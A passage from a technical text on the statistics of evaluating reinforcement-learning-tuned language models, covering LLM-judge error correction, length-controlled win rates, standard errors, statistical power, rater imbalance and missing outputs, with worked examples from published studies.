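LLaMA graded more consistently than Qwen but agreed less with people. Much of its error was leniency, which cancels out when the same judge grades both models. Its low correlation with the human grades is a bigger problem, because LLaMA's grades account for less than 8% of the variation in them. The judges' grades also correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human grades, so a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

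Noise in the human grades can't explain these results, since the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Length can't explain them either, because controlling for it changed the judges' correlations with people by less than 0.03. The type of question mattered much more. LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.592 for factual questions and 0.026 for mathematics. But all the answers came from one very weak model, and larger judges may do better on them. The agreement between annotators is also unusually high for open-ended answers, perhaps because the weak model's failures were obvious.

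A judge that always chooses its most probable next token (temperature zero) should repeat its grades even when they are poor, so high consistency is weak evidence that the grades are good. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges at temperature zero still changed some of their verdicts between runs. The same model won overall in all ten runs, whichever position its answers had, but the two models differed clearly in strength. A PPO model and its baseline may be more closely matched.

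The best evidence on ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with AlpacaEval's and found a rank correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 after they corrected AlpacaEval for answer length. This is impressive for a list that runs from very weak to very strong models. But a correlation of 0.98 across 38 models still corresponds to a typical error of about two places, and a PPO model and its baseline may be only a few places apart.

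Judges can agree about the winner and disagree about the size of the lead. Han and colleagues compared MindTailor, their system for writing supportive replies to people in distress, with ordinary prompting of the same language model. The results for two of the underlying models were:

| Underlying model | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge: GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.4% | 55.6% | 73.5% |
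| Gemma 4 | 62.4% | 82.8% | 86.5% |

MindTailor won every time, but its lead for Qwen2.5-14B was 194 Elo points according to one judge and 39 according to another. GPT-4o-mini was the judge most favourable to MindTailor in one row and the least favourable in the other, so applying a fixed correction to each judge would not bring their results into agreement.

Agreement with people also depends on which comparisons the evaluators check. Itzhak and colleagues report 89% agreement between their judges and human annotators, but they checked only a few dozen comparisons and selected short ones on which at least two judges agreed.

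### Correcting a judge's win rate

If people have also judged some of the pairs, evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Let $w$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the PPO model's answer, and $p$ the share on which the judge does. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it picks the PPO model's answer when people prefer that answer. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it picks the baseline's answer when people prefer the baseline's.

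The judge's verdicts for the PPO model include correct ones, from the share $w$ of prompts, and mistaken ones, from the share $1-w$:

$$p = q_1 w + (1-q_0)(1-w) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,w + 1 - q_0.$$

Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula requires $q_0 + q_1 > 1$, so the judge must do better than chance.

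Suppose the judge gives the PPO model a win rate of 58%, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65. The corrected win rate is

$$w = \frac{0.58 + 0.65 - 1}{0.65 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.23}{0.50} = 46\%.$$

People prefer the PPO model's answer on 46 of 100 prompts, and the judge also picks it on 39 of these. The judge wrongly picks the PPO model's answer on 19 of the other 54. The PPO model therefore appears to win on 58 prompts, although people prefer the baseline more often.

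The result reverses because the judge makes more errors in the PPO model's favour than against it. Equal error rates would only pull the win rate towards 50%, as random errors by human raters do. Showing each pair in both orders equalises the errors caused by a preference for one position, but not those caused by a preference for length if the PPO model writes longer answers. With the error rates in the example, the judge would give the PPO model a 60% win rate against an equally good model, so a reported win rate between 50% and 60% would mean the PPO model was actually worse.

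The formula also works for grades, but it needs more human labels. A seven-grade scale has 42 error rates instead of two, because the judge can mistake each true grade for any of the six others. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge is rarely off by more than one or two grades.

### What the correction costs

Evaluators have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration sample, a set of pairs that both people and the judge have compared. If people preferred the PPO model's answer in $m_1$ of these pairs and the baseline's in $m_0$, and the judge alone compared another $n$ pairs, the variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

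$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + w^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from the calibration sample. The denominator enlarges all three, because a small change in the judge's win rate corresponds to a larger change in people's preferences.

In the example, with $n = 1{,}000$, the win rate based on the judge's verdicts is 58 ± 3%, which seems to show a clear win. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the corrected win rate would be 46 ± 6%. When they are estimated from a calibration sample of 100 pairs of each kind, it is 46 ± 13%, so either model might be better. More judge verdicts would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 12 points.

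If the 200 human judgements came from a random sample of the prompts, they would give a margin of only 7 points by themselves, so using the judge here makes the estimate less precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Lee and colleagues also discuss, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the calibration sample to the judge's win rate. Here it gives 58 − 12 = 46%, with a margin of 7.5 points, which is much smaller than 13 but no better than the margin from the human judgements alone.

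When two models are about equally good and the judge's error rates are equal, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a better estimate than the same number of human judgements only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval data. The calculation treats the human label as the truth, which is a demanding standard given that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

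Lee and colleagues tested the correction by estimating the win rates of six Chatbot Arena models from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration sample. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95–99% of trials. But their margins ranged from about 9 to 13 points, too wide to detect a modest gain from PPO.

### Error rates from other models' answers

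A judge's error rates, measured once, may not apply to a new model. The formula allows the calibration sample to have a different win rate from the evaluation, but it assumes that $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same in both. Lee and colleagues warn that length, style or the type of prompt could change these values. Their test on Chatbot Arena could not reveal this problem because they split each model's comparisons at random into calibration and test sets.

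Such a change is likely with PPO answers. Suppose evaluators calibrate the judge on pairs from two other models that write answers of similar length, and find a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 each. Correcting the example's 58% with these values gives a win rate of 66% instead of 46%. The judge is right about three quarters of the time on both sets of pairs, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the error. A reward model may also share some of the judge's preferences, in which case PPO will have produced more of the answers that mislead the judge.

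The safest calibration sample is a random selection of the PPO and baseline answer pairs being compared. If evaluators must use older data, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's results and then combining them. This helps only with differences that the evaluators thought to measure.

### Length-controlled win rates

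Dubois and colleagues correct for length without any new human judgements. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and the opponent $o$ on prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - \theta_o + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_o}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_o)\,\gamma_x.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The first two terms are the strengths of the model and the opponent, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_o$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on that difference. Because tanh levels off, making a very long answer even longer has little effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the two $\psi$ terms measure how much that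 difficulty affects each model.

The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the prompts when the length term is set to zero and all the other terms keep their fitted values. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the opponent's. For example, suppose a model is exactly as strong as the opponent, $\phi$ is 0.8 and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.61, so the ordinary win rate is 65%, while the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

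Length control makes it much harder to raise a model's score by asking for longer answers. Depending on the instructions, the GPT-4 preview model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

The regression learns the effect of length from differences between prompts, so it can wrongly attribute other patterns to length. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only strong ones about as long as the opponent's. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the basic regression attributed the failures to length and raised it to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small reduced the figure to 12.2%. If a PPO model always writes much more than its opponent, there are no answers of equal length to compare, so the corrected win rate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

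### When longer answers are better

Setting the length term to zero removes the benefit of useful detail as well as padding. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared the correction with human preferences. They gave GPT-4 different instructions about how to answer and measured the win rate of the resulting answers against its ordinary ones.

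| Requested answer | Human raters | LLM judge | LLM judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of the human raters each time, but controlling for length moved it up to 24 points away from them. For the answers that people liked best, the correction turned a clear win into a narrow loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. Yet the same correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's. Both results could be true. Developers may have tuned some models to exploit the judge's preference for length, while a capable model asked for more detail may add detail that people want.

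People may also overvalue length, so their preference for the longer answers does not prove that they were better. But if the aim is to estimate what people prefer, as it is for $\Delta$, a length-controlled win rate can miss part of a real gain. It is more useful for checking whether a PPO model has learned anything besides writing more.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference of similar length instead. They had GPT-4 write references in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and used the range that matched each answer's length. With these references, the judge was within about 1 point of human raters for all three kinds of answer in the table.

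They also applied the method to the supervised Tülu 2 models and to versions further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers 39–45% longer. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points against AlpacaEval's usual opponent and by 7.0 points against references of matching length. The matched references were easier to beat, so the two gains start from different win rates. The Bradley–Terry conversion implies that the largest DPO model would beat its supervised counterpart 70% of the time by the usual measure and 64% at matched length. For the two smaller models, the implied win rate falls from 71–73% to 62–63%. All of these figures rest on win rates below 20%, where the conversion probably exaggerates, but the DPO models still lead at every size.

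## Small and unbalanced evaluation sets

A PPO model that wins 60% of comparisons on one set of 100 prompts could easily win 55% or 65% on another set from the same source. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation and shrinks as evaluators add prompts. If the PPO model gets more of the easy prompts or lenient raters, a larger evaluation with the same imbalance makes the result look more certain without correcting the bias.

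### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose there are no ties, and score each prompt 1 if the PPO model wins and 0 if it loses. If the true win rate is $w$, the average score is also $w$. A win lies $1-w$ above this average and a loss lies $w$ below it, so the variance of a single score is

$$w(1-w)^2 + (1-w)w^2 = w(1-w).$$

If the prompts are independent draws from their population, averaging $n$ scores divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

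$$\text{SE}(w) = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

With 100 prompts and a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The observed win rate roughly follows a normal distribution, so the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about ±10 points. AlpacaEval uses 805 prompts, which gives ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

The ± sign can mean either one standard error or a 95% margin, as it does in the InstructGPT and summarization studies, but readers can often tell which from the number of prompts. If a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts comes with "± 1.8 points", that must be one standard error, because a 95% margin that narrow would require nearly 3,000 prompts.

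Ties reduce the variance. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, the variance of a single score is $w(1-w) - t/4$. With 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, the margin is ±8.0 points, compared with ±9.6 for 60 wins and 40 losses. The variance also falls when a judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, as AlpacaEval's does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models applied the formula for 0-or-1 scores to fractional ones, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

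Some published differences between training methods are smaller than one standard error. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on TULU, RLSR's win rate without length control was half a point lower than that of supervised fine-tuning. Each win rate was measured on 805 prompts and has a standard error of up to 1.1 points, so this gap is no reason to prefer either method.

### The standard error of a paired difference

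For grades, let $d_i$ be the PPO model's grade on prompt $i$ minus the baseline's grade on the same prompt. The estimated gain is the mean $\bar d$, with standard error

$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2.$$

The PPO model's leads of 2, 5 and 0 points on the three Reddit posts described earlier average 2.3, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a standard error of 1.5. With so few prompts, $s_d$ is a rough estimate, so the multiplier must come from Student's t distribution, which gives 4.3 instead of 1.96. The resulting 95% interval runs from −3.9 to 8.6 points. Its upper end exceeds 6, the largest difference possible on a 7-point scale, so three prompts give almost no information about the model's average lead.

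The spread of the differences depends on how closely the two models' grades move together. If the grades have standard deviations $s_P$ and $s_B$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$s_d^2 = s_P^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_P s_B.$$

Suppose each model's grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between the two models' grades is 0.5 because hard prompts lower both. Then $s_d$ is also 1.5, and 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.15. If each model answered a separate set of 100 prompts, the correlation would be zero and the standard error would be 0.21. Reaching the paired design's standard error of 0.15 would then take 200 prompts per model.

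*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired analysis for this reason, but its worked example understates the benefit. The example assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing lowers the variance of a single difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula above gives 1/12, half the unpaired variance.

### How many prompts a gain requires

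Power is the probability that an evaluation finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. At the usual 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all evaluations would fall short. For 80% power, the conventional target, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. To detect a gain of $\delta$, evaluators therefore need

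$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\, s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

prompts, where $s$ is the standard deviation for a single prompt. For a win rate near 50%, $s$ is about 0.5 and $\delta$ is the distance from 50%. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 for paired differences in grades.

| True difference | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Win rate of 52% | about 4,900 |
| Win rate of 55% | about 780 |
| Win rate of 60% | about 195 |
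| 0.1 points on a 7-point scale | about 1,760 |
| 0.3 points | about 195 |
| 0.6 points | about 50 |

An evaluation with 100 prompts in each category can reliably detect a win rate of about 64% within a category, but not one of 55% or 60%. The film-review study by Ramamurthy and colleagues used 100 texts per model. If paired differences had a standard deviation of 1 point, that sample would reliably detect only gains of 0.28 points or more, and the study measured a gain of 0.21 points for PPO.

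*Adding Error Bars to Evals* applies the same calculation to a difference of 3 percentage points in the average score, gets 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 969 is based on the variance of 1/9; with 1/12, about 730 questions would be enough. The calculation requires a guess at the variance, preferably from earlier data, and a decision about the smallest gain worth detecting. Using the gain just observed in the evaluation doesn't help, because the resulting "power" only restates the p value.

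When a model's answers are sampled at random, the variance of its average score comes partly from the answers and partly from the prompts. Evaluators can reduce the variance from the answers by drawing several per prompt and averaging their scores. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, drawing two answers per prompt instead of one lowers the total variance by a third, and drawing four lowers it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are drawn, because the variation between prompts remains.

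Setting the temperature to zero also removes the randomness, but it doesn't reduce the variance in the same way. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of difficulty, the model would then always get half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The variance would be as large as with one random answer per question, and extra answers could no longer reduce it. If users run the model at a higher temperature, the test would also measure a different system from the one they use.

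### Extra raters and related prompts

Three raters who grade the same 100 answers produce 300 grades, but these contain less information than single grades of 300 answers. If one rater gives an answer a high grade, the others probably will too. With $m$ grades per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between grades of the same prompt, the number of independent grades that would be equally informative is

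$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 prompts, three raters and a correlation of 0.5 between grades of the same prompt, the effective sample size is 300/2, or 150. Adding more raters could not raise it above 200. Treating the 300 grades as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. The simplest way to avoid this error is to average the grades for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

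Prompts can be related too. An evaluation set might contain ten prompts from each of 20 customers, and a model that handles one of a customer's prompts well may also do well on that customer's other nine. With a correlation of 0.2 within customers, the same formula gives the 200 prompts an effective sample size of about 70.

Clustered standard errors account for such groups by squaring each group's total deviation from the mean, instead of squaring each score's deviation separately:

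$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} T_g^2}, \qquad T_g = \sum_{k \in g} (s_k - \bar s).$$

Here $T_g$ is the sum of the deviations $s_k - \bar s$ of the scores in group $g$ from the overall mean $\bar s$. If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. For a comparison of two models, the paired differences replace the scores.

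Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

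### The size of published human evaluations

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. The survey included 117 comparisons between a new model and the best baseline, drawn from 41 papers that used graded human evaluations. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and only 18% had more than 200. The most common design had three ratings per item. Papers often left out details that readers need to assess precision. They did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the number of raters for 28%.

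Statistical tests were also uncommon. Among 97 human evaluations of all types, 24% reported some kind of significance test, while 63% marked the best results with bold type or a star.

Card and colleagues estimated the power of such designs by fitting mixed-effects models to several large sets of human grades and using them to simulate new experiments. They rescaled all grades to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 corresponds to 0.6 points on a 7-point scale. Every simulated rater graded every item, and raters could differ in severity and in how much they preferred one model to the other.

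With the high-variance settings, which were typical of most of the datasets, an evaluation with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more (1.2 points on a 7-point scale). With the low-variance settings, an evaluation with 100 items needed at least ten raters to detect a difference of 0.05 (0.3 points).

A formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. If $m$ raters all grade both models' answers to $n$ prompts, the variance of the estimated gain is

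$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the gain between raters, $\sigma_x$ its standard deviation between prompts, and $\sigma_e$ the remaining random error in a single grade. The high-variance settings are 0.11, 0.14 and 0.26. With three raters and 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.068, and 2.8 times this is 0.19, close to the simulated result.

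The raters' different preferences account for 86% of that variance. Even an unlimited number of prompts would therefore lower the smallest detectable difference only from 0.19 to 0.18, while ten raters on the same 100 prompts would lower it to 0.11. The calculation with 150 effective grades left out these preferences. Adding raters improves precision more than adding prompts when the same few people do all the grading and disagree about which model is better.

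This result depends on having very few raters. Studies that spread the work over dozens of people already have a small first term, so the number of prompts matters more for them. The simulations also treat grades as normally distributed, which Card and colleagues acknowledge is not quite right.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power hides real gains and also inflates the gains that studies do find. Suppose the PPO model's true win rate is 55% and many research groups each test it on 100 prompts. A group needs an observed win rate of about 60% to call the result significant, and only about one group in six gets it. Those groups average about 62%, a 12-point lead over 50% when the true lead is 5 points. Even though no group has made a mistake, a reader who sees only the significant results will think the model is much better than it is.

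With 780 prompts, a win rate of 53.5% is enough for statistical significance. Most groups now find a significant difference, and the average win rate among those that do is 55.6%, so the exaggeration nearly disappears.

The same happens when evaluators count correct answers. In an example by Card and colleagues, the new model alone is right on 6% of questions and the old model alone on 4%, so the new model is 2 percentage points more accurate. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

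If this kind of exaggeration had affected published results, small studies should report larger gains than large ones. In the EMNLP survey, gains fell slightly as the number of items rose, but the correlation was only −0.07 and far from significant. Many of the surveyed studies were small enough for the problem to arise, but the survey does not show how often it did.

### Intervals for small sets

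The normal interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can fail badly when there are few prompts. If the PPO model wins all 20 of its comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% ± 0.

The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with repeated sampling from the data. A program draws $n$ prompts at random with replacement from an evaluation set of $n$ prompts, so some can repeat and others can be left out, and calculates the win rate or mean difference for the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to include a prompt's answers from both models and all of its grades, or the bootstrap will treat related grades as independent. The method is useful for statistics without a simple formula for the standard error. But it can only resample outcomes already in the data, so after 20 wins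 in 20 comparisons, every bootstrap sample has a win rate of 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this by including the true win rates that are compatible with the result, judging each candidate rate by the standard error it implies rather than one estimated from the data. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, often a uniform one in which all win rates are equally likely, and updates it with the results. After $W$ wins in $n$ comparisons, the uniform prior becomes a Beta distribution with parameters $W+1$ and $n-W+1$, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

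| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wins in 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 60 wins in 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 50.2% to 69.1% | 50.2% to 69.1% |

The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that the PPO model is really better than its opponent, which is about 98% for 60 wins in 100. Many readers wrongly think a p value gives this probability.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

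Normal intervals fall short of their stated coverage mostly when the success rate is near 0 or 1. With 100 prompts, a 95% normal interval contains the true win rate 94.3% of the time if that rate is 50%, but only 88% of the time if it is 5%. A direct comparison between a PPO model and its baseline often gives a win rate near 50%, where the choice of interval hardly matters. The choice matters more in comparisons with a much stronger opponent, such as those in which the Llama model won 4% of the time before RLSR and 11% after it, although using 805 prompts makes normal intervals more reliable even at those rates.

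Reliable intervals are harder to get for paired and clustered data. Bowyer and colleagues found that, for small paired comparisons of correct and incorrect answers, all the non-Bayesian methods they tested gave intervals that were too narrow. For grouped questions, clustered standard errors also failed when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. These tests favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulated success rates came from the same distribution that the methods assumed. In further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than those based on a normal approximation.

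*Adding Error Bars to Evals* accepts the normal interval more readily than Bowyer and colleagues do, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The two positions mostly concern different cases, since the normal interval is justified for large sets and Bowyer and colleagues object to its use on small ones. Neither paper tested intervals for the mean of grades on a 1-to-7 scale. For these, the t distribution is a reasonable choice unless a few extreme differences dominate the result.

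### Unequal prompt categories

All of these intervals are valid only if the evaluation set resembles the population of prompts. Suppose a set has 80 writing prompts and 20 programming prompts, and the PPO model wins on 60% of the writing prompts and 40% of the programming prompts. Its overall win rate is 56%. If users ask for writing and programming equally often, its win rate on their prompts is 50%.

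Evaluators can correct this by weighting each category by its share of real use, $\pi_c$:

$$w = \sum_c \pi_c w_c, \qquad \text{SE}(w) = \sqrt{\sum_c \pi_c^2\,\frac{w_c(1-w_c)}{n_c}}.$$

The weighted win rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of ±12 points. A set with 50 prompts of each kind would have given ±9.6 points. With the weighting, the 100 prompts give an estimate only as precise as 64 evenly split prompts would, because half of the estimate depends on 20 programming prompts.

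Reweighting can't help with a category that has no prompts, and it requires evaluators to know what users ask for. It also assumes that the prompts within each category are representative. If the 20 programming prompts are all requests for short scripts, evaluators can't learn how the model handles large projects by giving those prompts more weight.

Reporting each category separately avoids having to choose weights but leaves few prompts for each result. The programming win rate of 40% has a margin of ±21 points. With ten categories, there is also a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference between two equally good models. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, removes most of these false positives. With 100 prompts in each of ten categories, a win rate then has to be at least 14 points from 50% to count as significant.

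### Unequal numbers of answers

Studies sometimes collect more answers from one model than from the other, perhaps because the baseline's results come from an earlier project. If the two models answered different prompts, the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. With equal standard deviations, 900 answers from the PPO model and 100 from the baseline give the same precision as 180 from each, although an even split would have given 500 from each.

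Differences in prompt difficulty are a bigger problem here than imprecision. If the PPO model's 900 prompts are easier than the other model's 100, the PPO model can get higher grades without being better at answering. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the models only on prompts that both answered. However, these shared prompts may not be typical of the rest, especially if some answers are missing because a model failed.

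### Missing answers

A study of process diagrams is an extreme case of this problem. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on examples, then applied GSPO, a relative of GRPO. They evaluated each model on 105 new descriptions with automatic metrics, not human raters, and the same metrics had served as the reward. The study therefore can't show whether people would prefer the diagrams produced after GSPO, but it shows how much missing outputs can matter.

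An output was valid if a program could convert it into a diagram with at least two elements. Only valid diagrams received quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for syntactic quality, which measures how well a diagram follows the rules of the notation. It uses the version of reinforcement learning that weighted all three kinds of quality equally. The last row and the number of shared descriptions were calculated from the published figures.

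| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid diagrams, supervised model | 36 of 105 | 78 of 105 |
| Valid diagrams, after reinforcement learning | 102 of 105 | 101 of 105 |
| Descriptions with valid diagrams from both | 33 to 36 | 74 to 78 |
| Gain, each model's valid diagrams | 0.102 | 0.019 |
| Gain, shared descriptions only | 0.092 | 0.032 |
| Gain, invalid diagrams counted as 0 | 0.617 | 0.209 |

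Rombach and colleagues ran their significance tests only on the shared descriptions. For Llama, this excludes about two thirds of the evaluation set, because the supervised model failed on those descriptions. The gain of 0.092 therefore applies only to descriptions that the supervised model could already handle, and it doesn't include the largest change, a rise in valid outputs from 34% to 97%.

Qwen's supervised model seems to have failed on descriptions that were also harder for the reinforcement-learned model. The reinforcement-learned model's gain on shared descriptions was larger than the gap between the two overall averages, which implies that it scored about 0.90 on those descriptions and about 0.85 on the rest. Comparing the overall averages therefore understates its improvement, because only its average includes the harder descriptions. Llama's scores show no such pattern, so evaluators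 can't assume that missing answers always distort the result in the same direction.

Scores for valid outputs can also mislead the researchers themselves. Penalizing invalid outputs during training made no significant difference to the quality of Llama's valid diagrams. Rombach and colleagues suggest this is because the supervised Llama model already produced few invalid outputs, but 69 of its 105 outputs were invalid.

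The best rule depends on the use. If someone needs a working diagram and gets only one attempt, an invalid output is useless to them, which supports counting it as 0. If the software can detect failures and try again, the quality of valid diagrams and the number of attempts matter more. Reporting the validity rate next to the score for shared descriptions lets readers consider both, and the study reports the number of valid outputs.

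Human comparisons can be missing because a model refuses, an answer is cut off or a rater skips the prompt. Evaluators can check how much this matters by counting the missing comparisons first as losses and then as wins. Suppose the PPO model wins 54 of 90 completed comparisons, or 60%, and another ten are missing. Its win rate would be 54% if it had lost all ten and 64% if it had won them all, so it stays ahead on this set of prompts either way. With 42 wins in 70 completed comparisons and 30 missing, the win rate is still 60%, but the range is 42% to 72%.

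### Unequal rater assignment

Suppose two models are equally good, and a lenient rater gives every answer a 5 while a severe rater gives every answer a 4. The lenient rater grades 70% of the PPO model's answers and 30% of the supervised baseline's, and the severe rater grades the others. The mean grades are

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 4 = 4.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 4 = 4.3.$$

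The PPO model appears to lead by 0.4 points. That is about six standard errors with 100 answers from each model, and nearly 20 with 1,000. A significance test can't detect the problem, because it can only rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between the grades.

The most reliable solution is a crossed design, in which every rater grades both models' answers to the same prompts. Each rater's severity then cancels out, and the measured gain in the example is zero. If it costs too much to have everyone grade everything, evaluators can divide the prompts among the raters and have the same person grade both answers to a prompt. This still removes constant differences in severity and difficulty. But a person who grades both answers may judge one by comparison with the other, and may learn to recognise the PPO model's style.

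Random assignment gives each model the same share of lenient grading on average, but chance can still leave an imbalance. If evaluators toss a coin for each of 100 answers per model, the typical false gap in the example is 0.07 points. If they toss once for each batch of ten answers, it is 0.22 points, because ten tosses per model typically split less evenly than 100.

After grading, evaluators can calculate the gain separately for each rater and average the results. In the example, the gain is zero for both raters, so the false lead disappears. The adjustment loses some precision, and the loss grows as the split becomes more uneven. With a 70:30 split, the adjusted estimate is as precise as one from a balanced design with 16% fewer answers. With a 95:5 split, the equivalent reduction is about 80%, because each rater's gain depends on only a few answers from one of the models.

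The mixed-effects model, which has a term for each rater, makes a similar correction for many raters with different workloads. Neither method settles what to do when raters prefer different models. If the severe rater dislikes long answers and gives the PPO model's answers a 3.5, the two raters' gains are 0 and −0.5, and the overall gain depends on how much weight each rater gets. Evaluators then have to decide whether these two raters represent the users.

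Both adjustments also need raters who graded answers from both models. If the lenient rater had graded only the PPO model's answers and the severe rater only the baseline's, the evaluators would have to ask each rater to grade some of the other model's answers.

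## What else can produce a gain: length, decoding, tuning and shared preferences

A balanced evaluation with enough prompts can show that raters prefer the PPO model's answers, but not why. PPO usually makes answers longer and less varied. It also uses human comparisons that were not used to train the supervised baseline, and it may train the model toward the particular preferences of the people or judge who later grade it. Developers can test most of these explanations by adding another model, or another way of sampling, to the comparison.

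### Longer answers

The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model in the summarization study still beat the posters' summaries after the 5-point correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of this model's lead over the supervised baseline of the same size. Their reward model probably encouraged the extra length. The researchers had raters make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did for 82.8% of the edits, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

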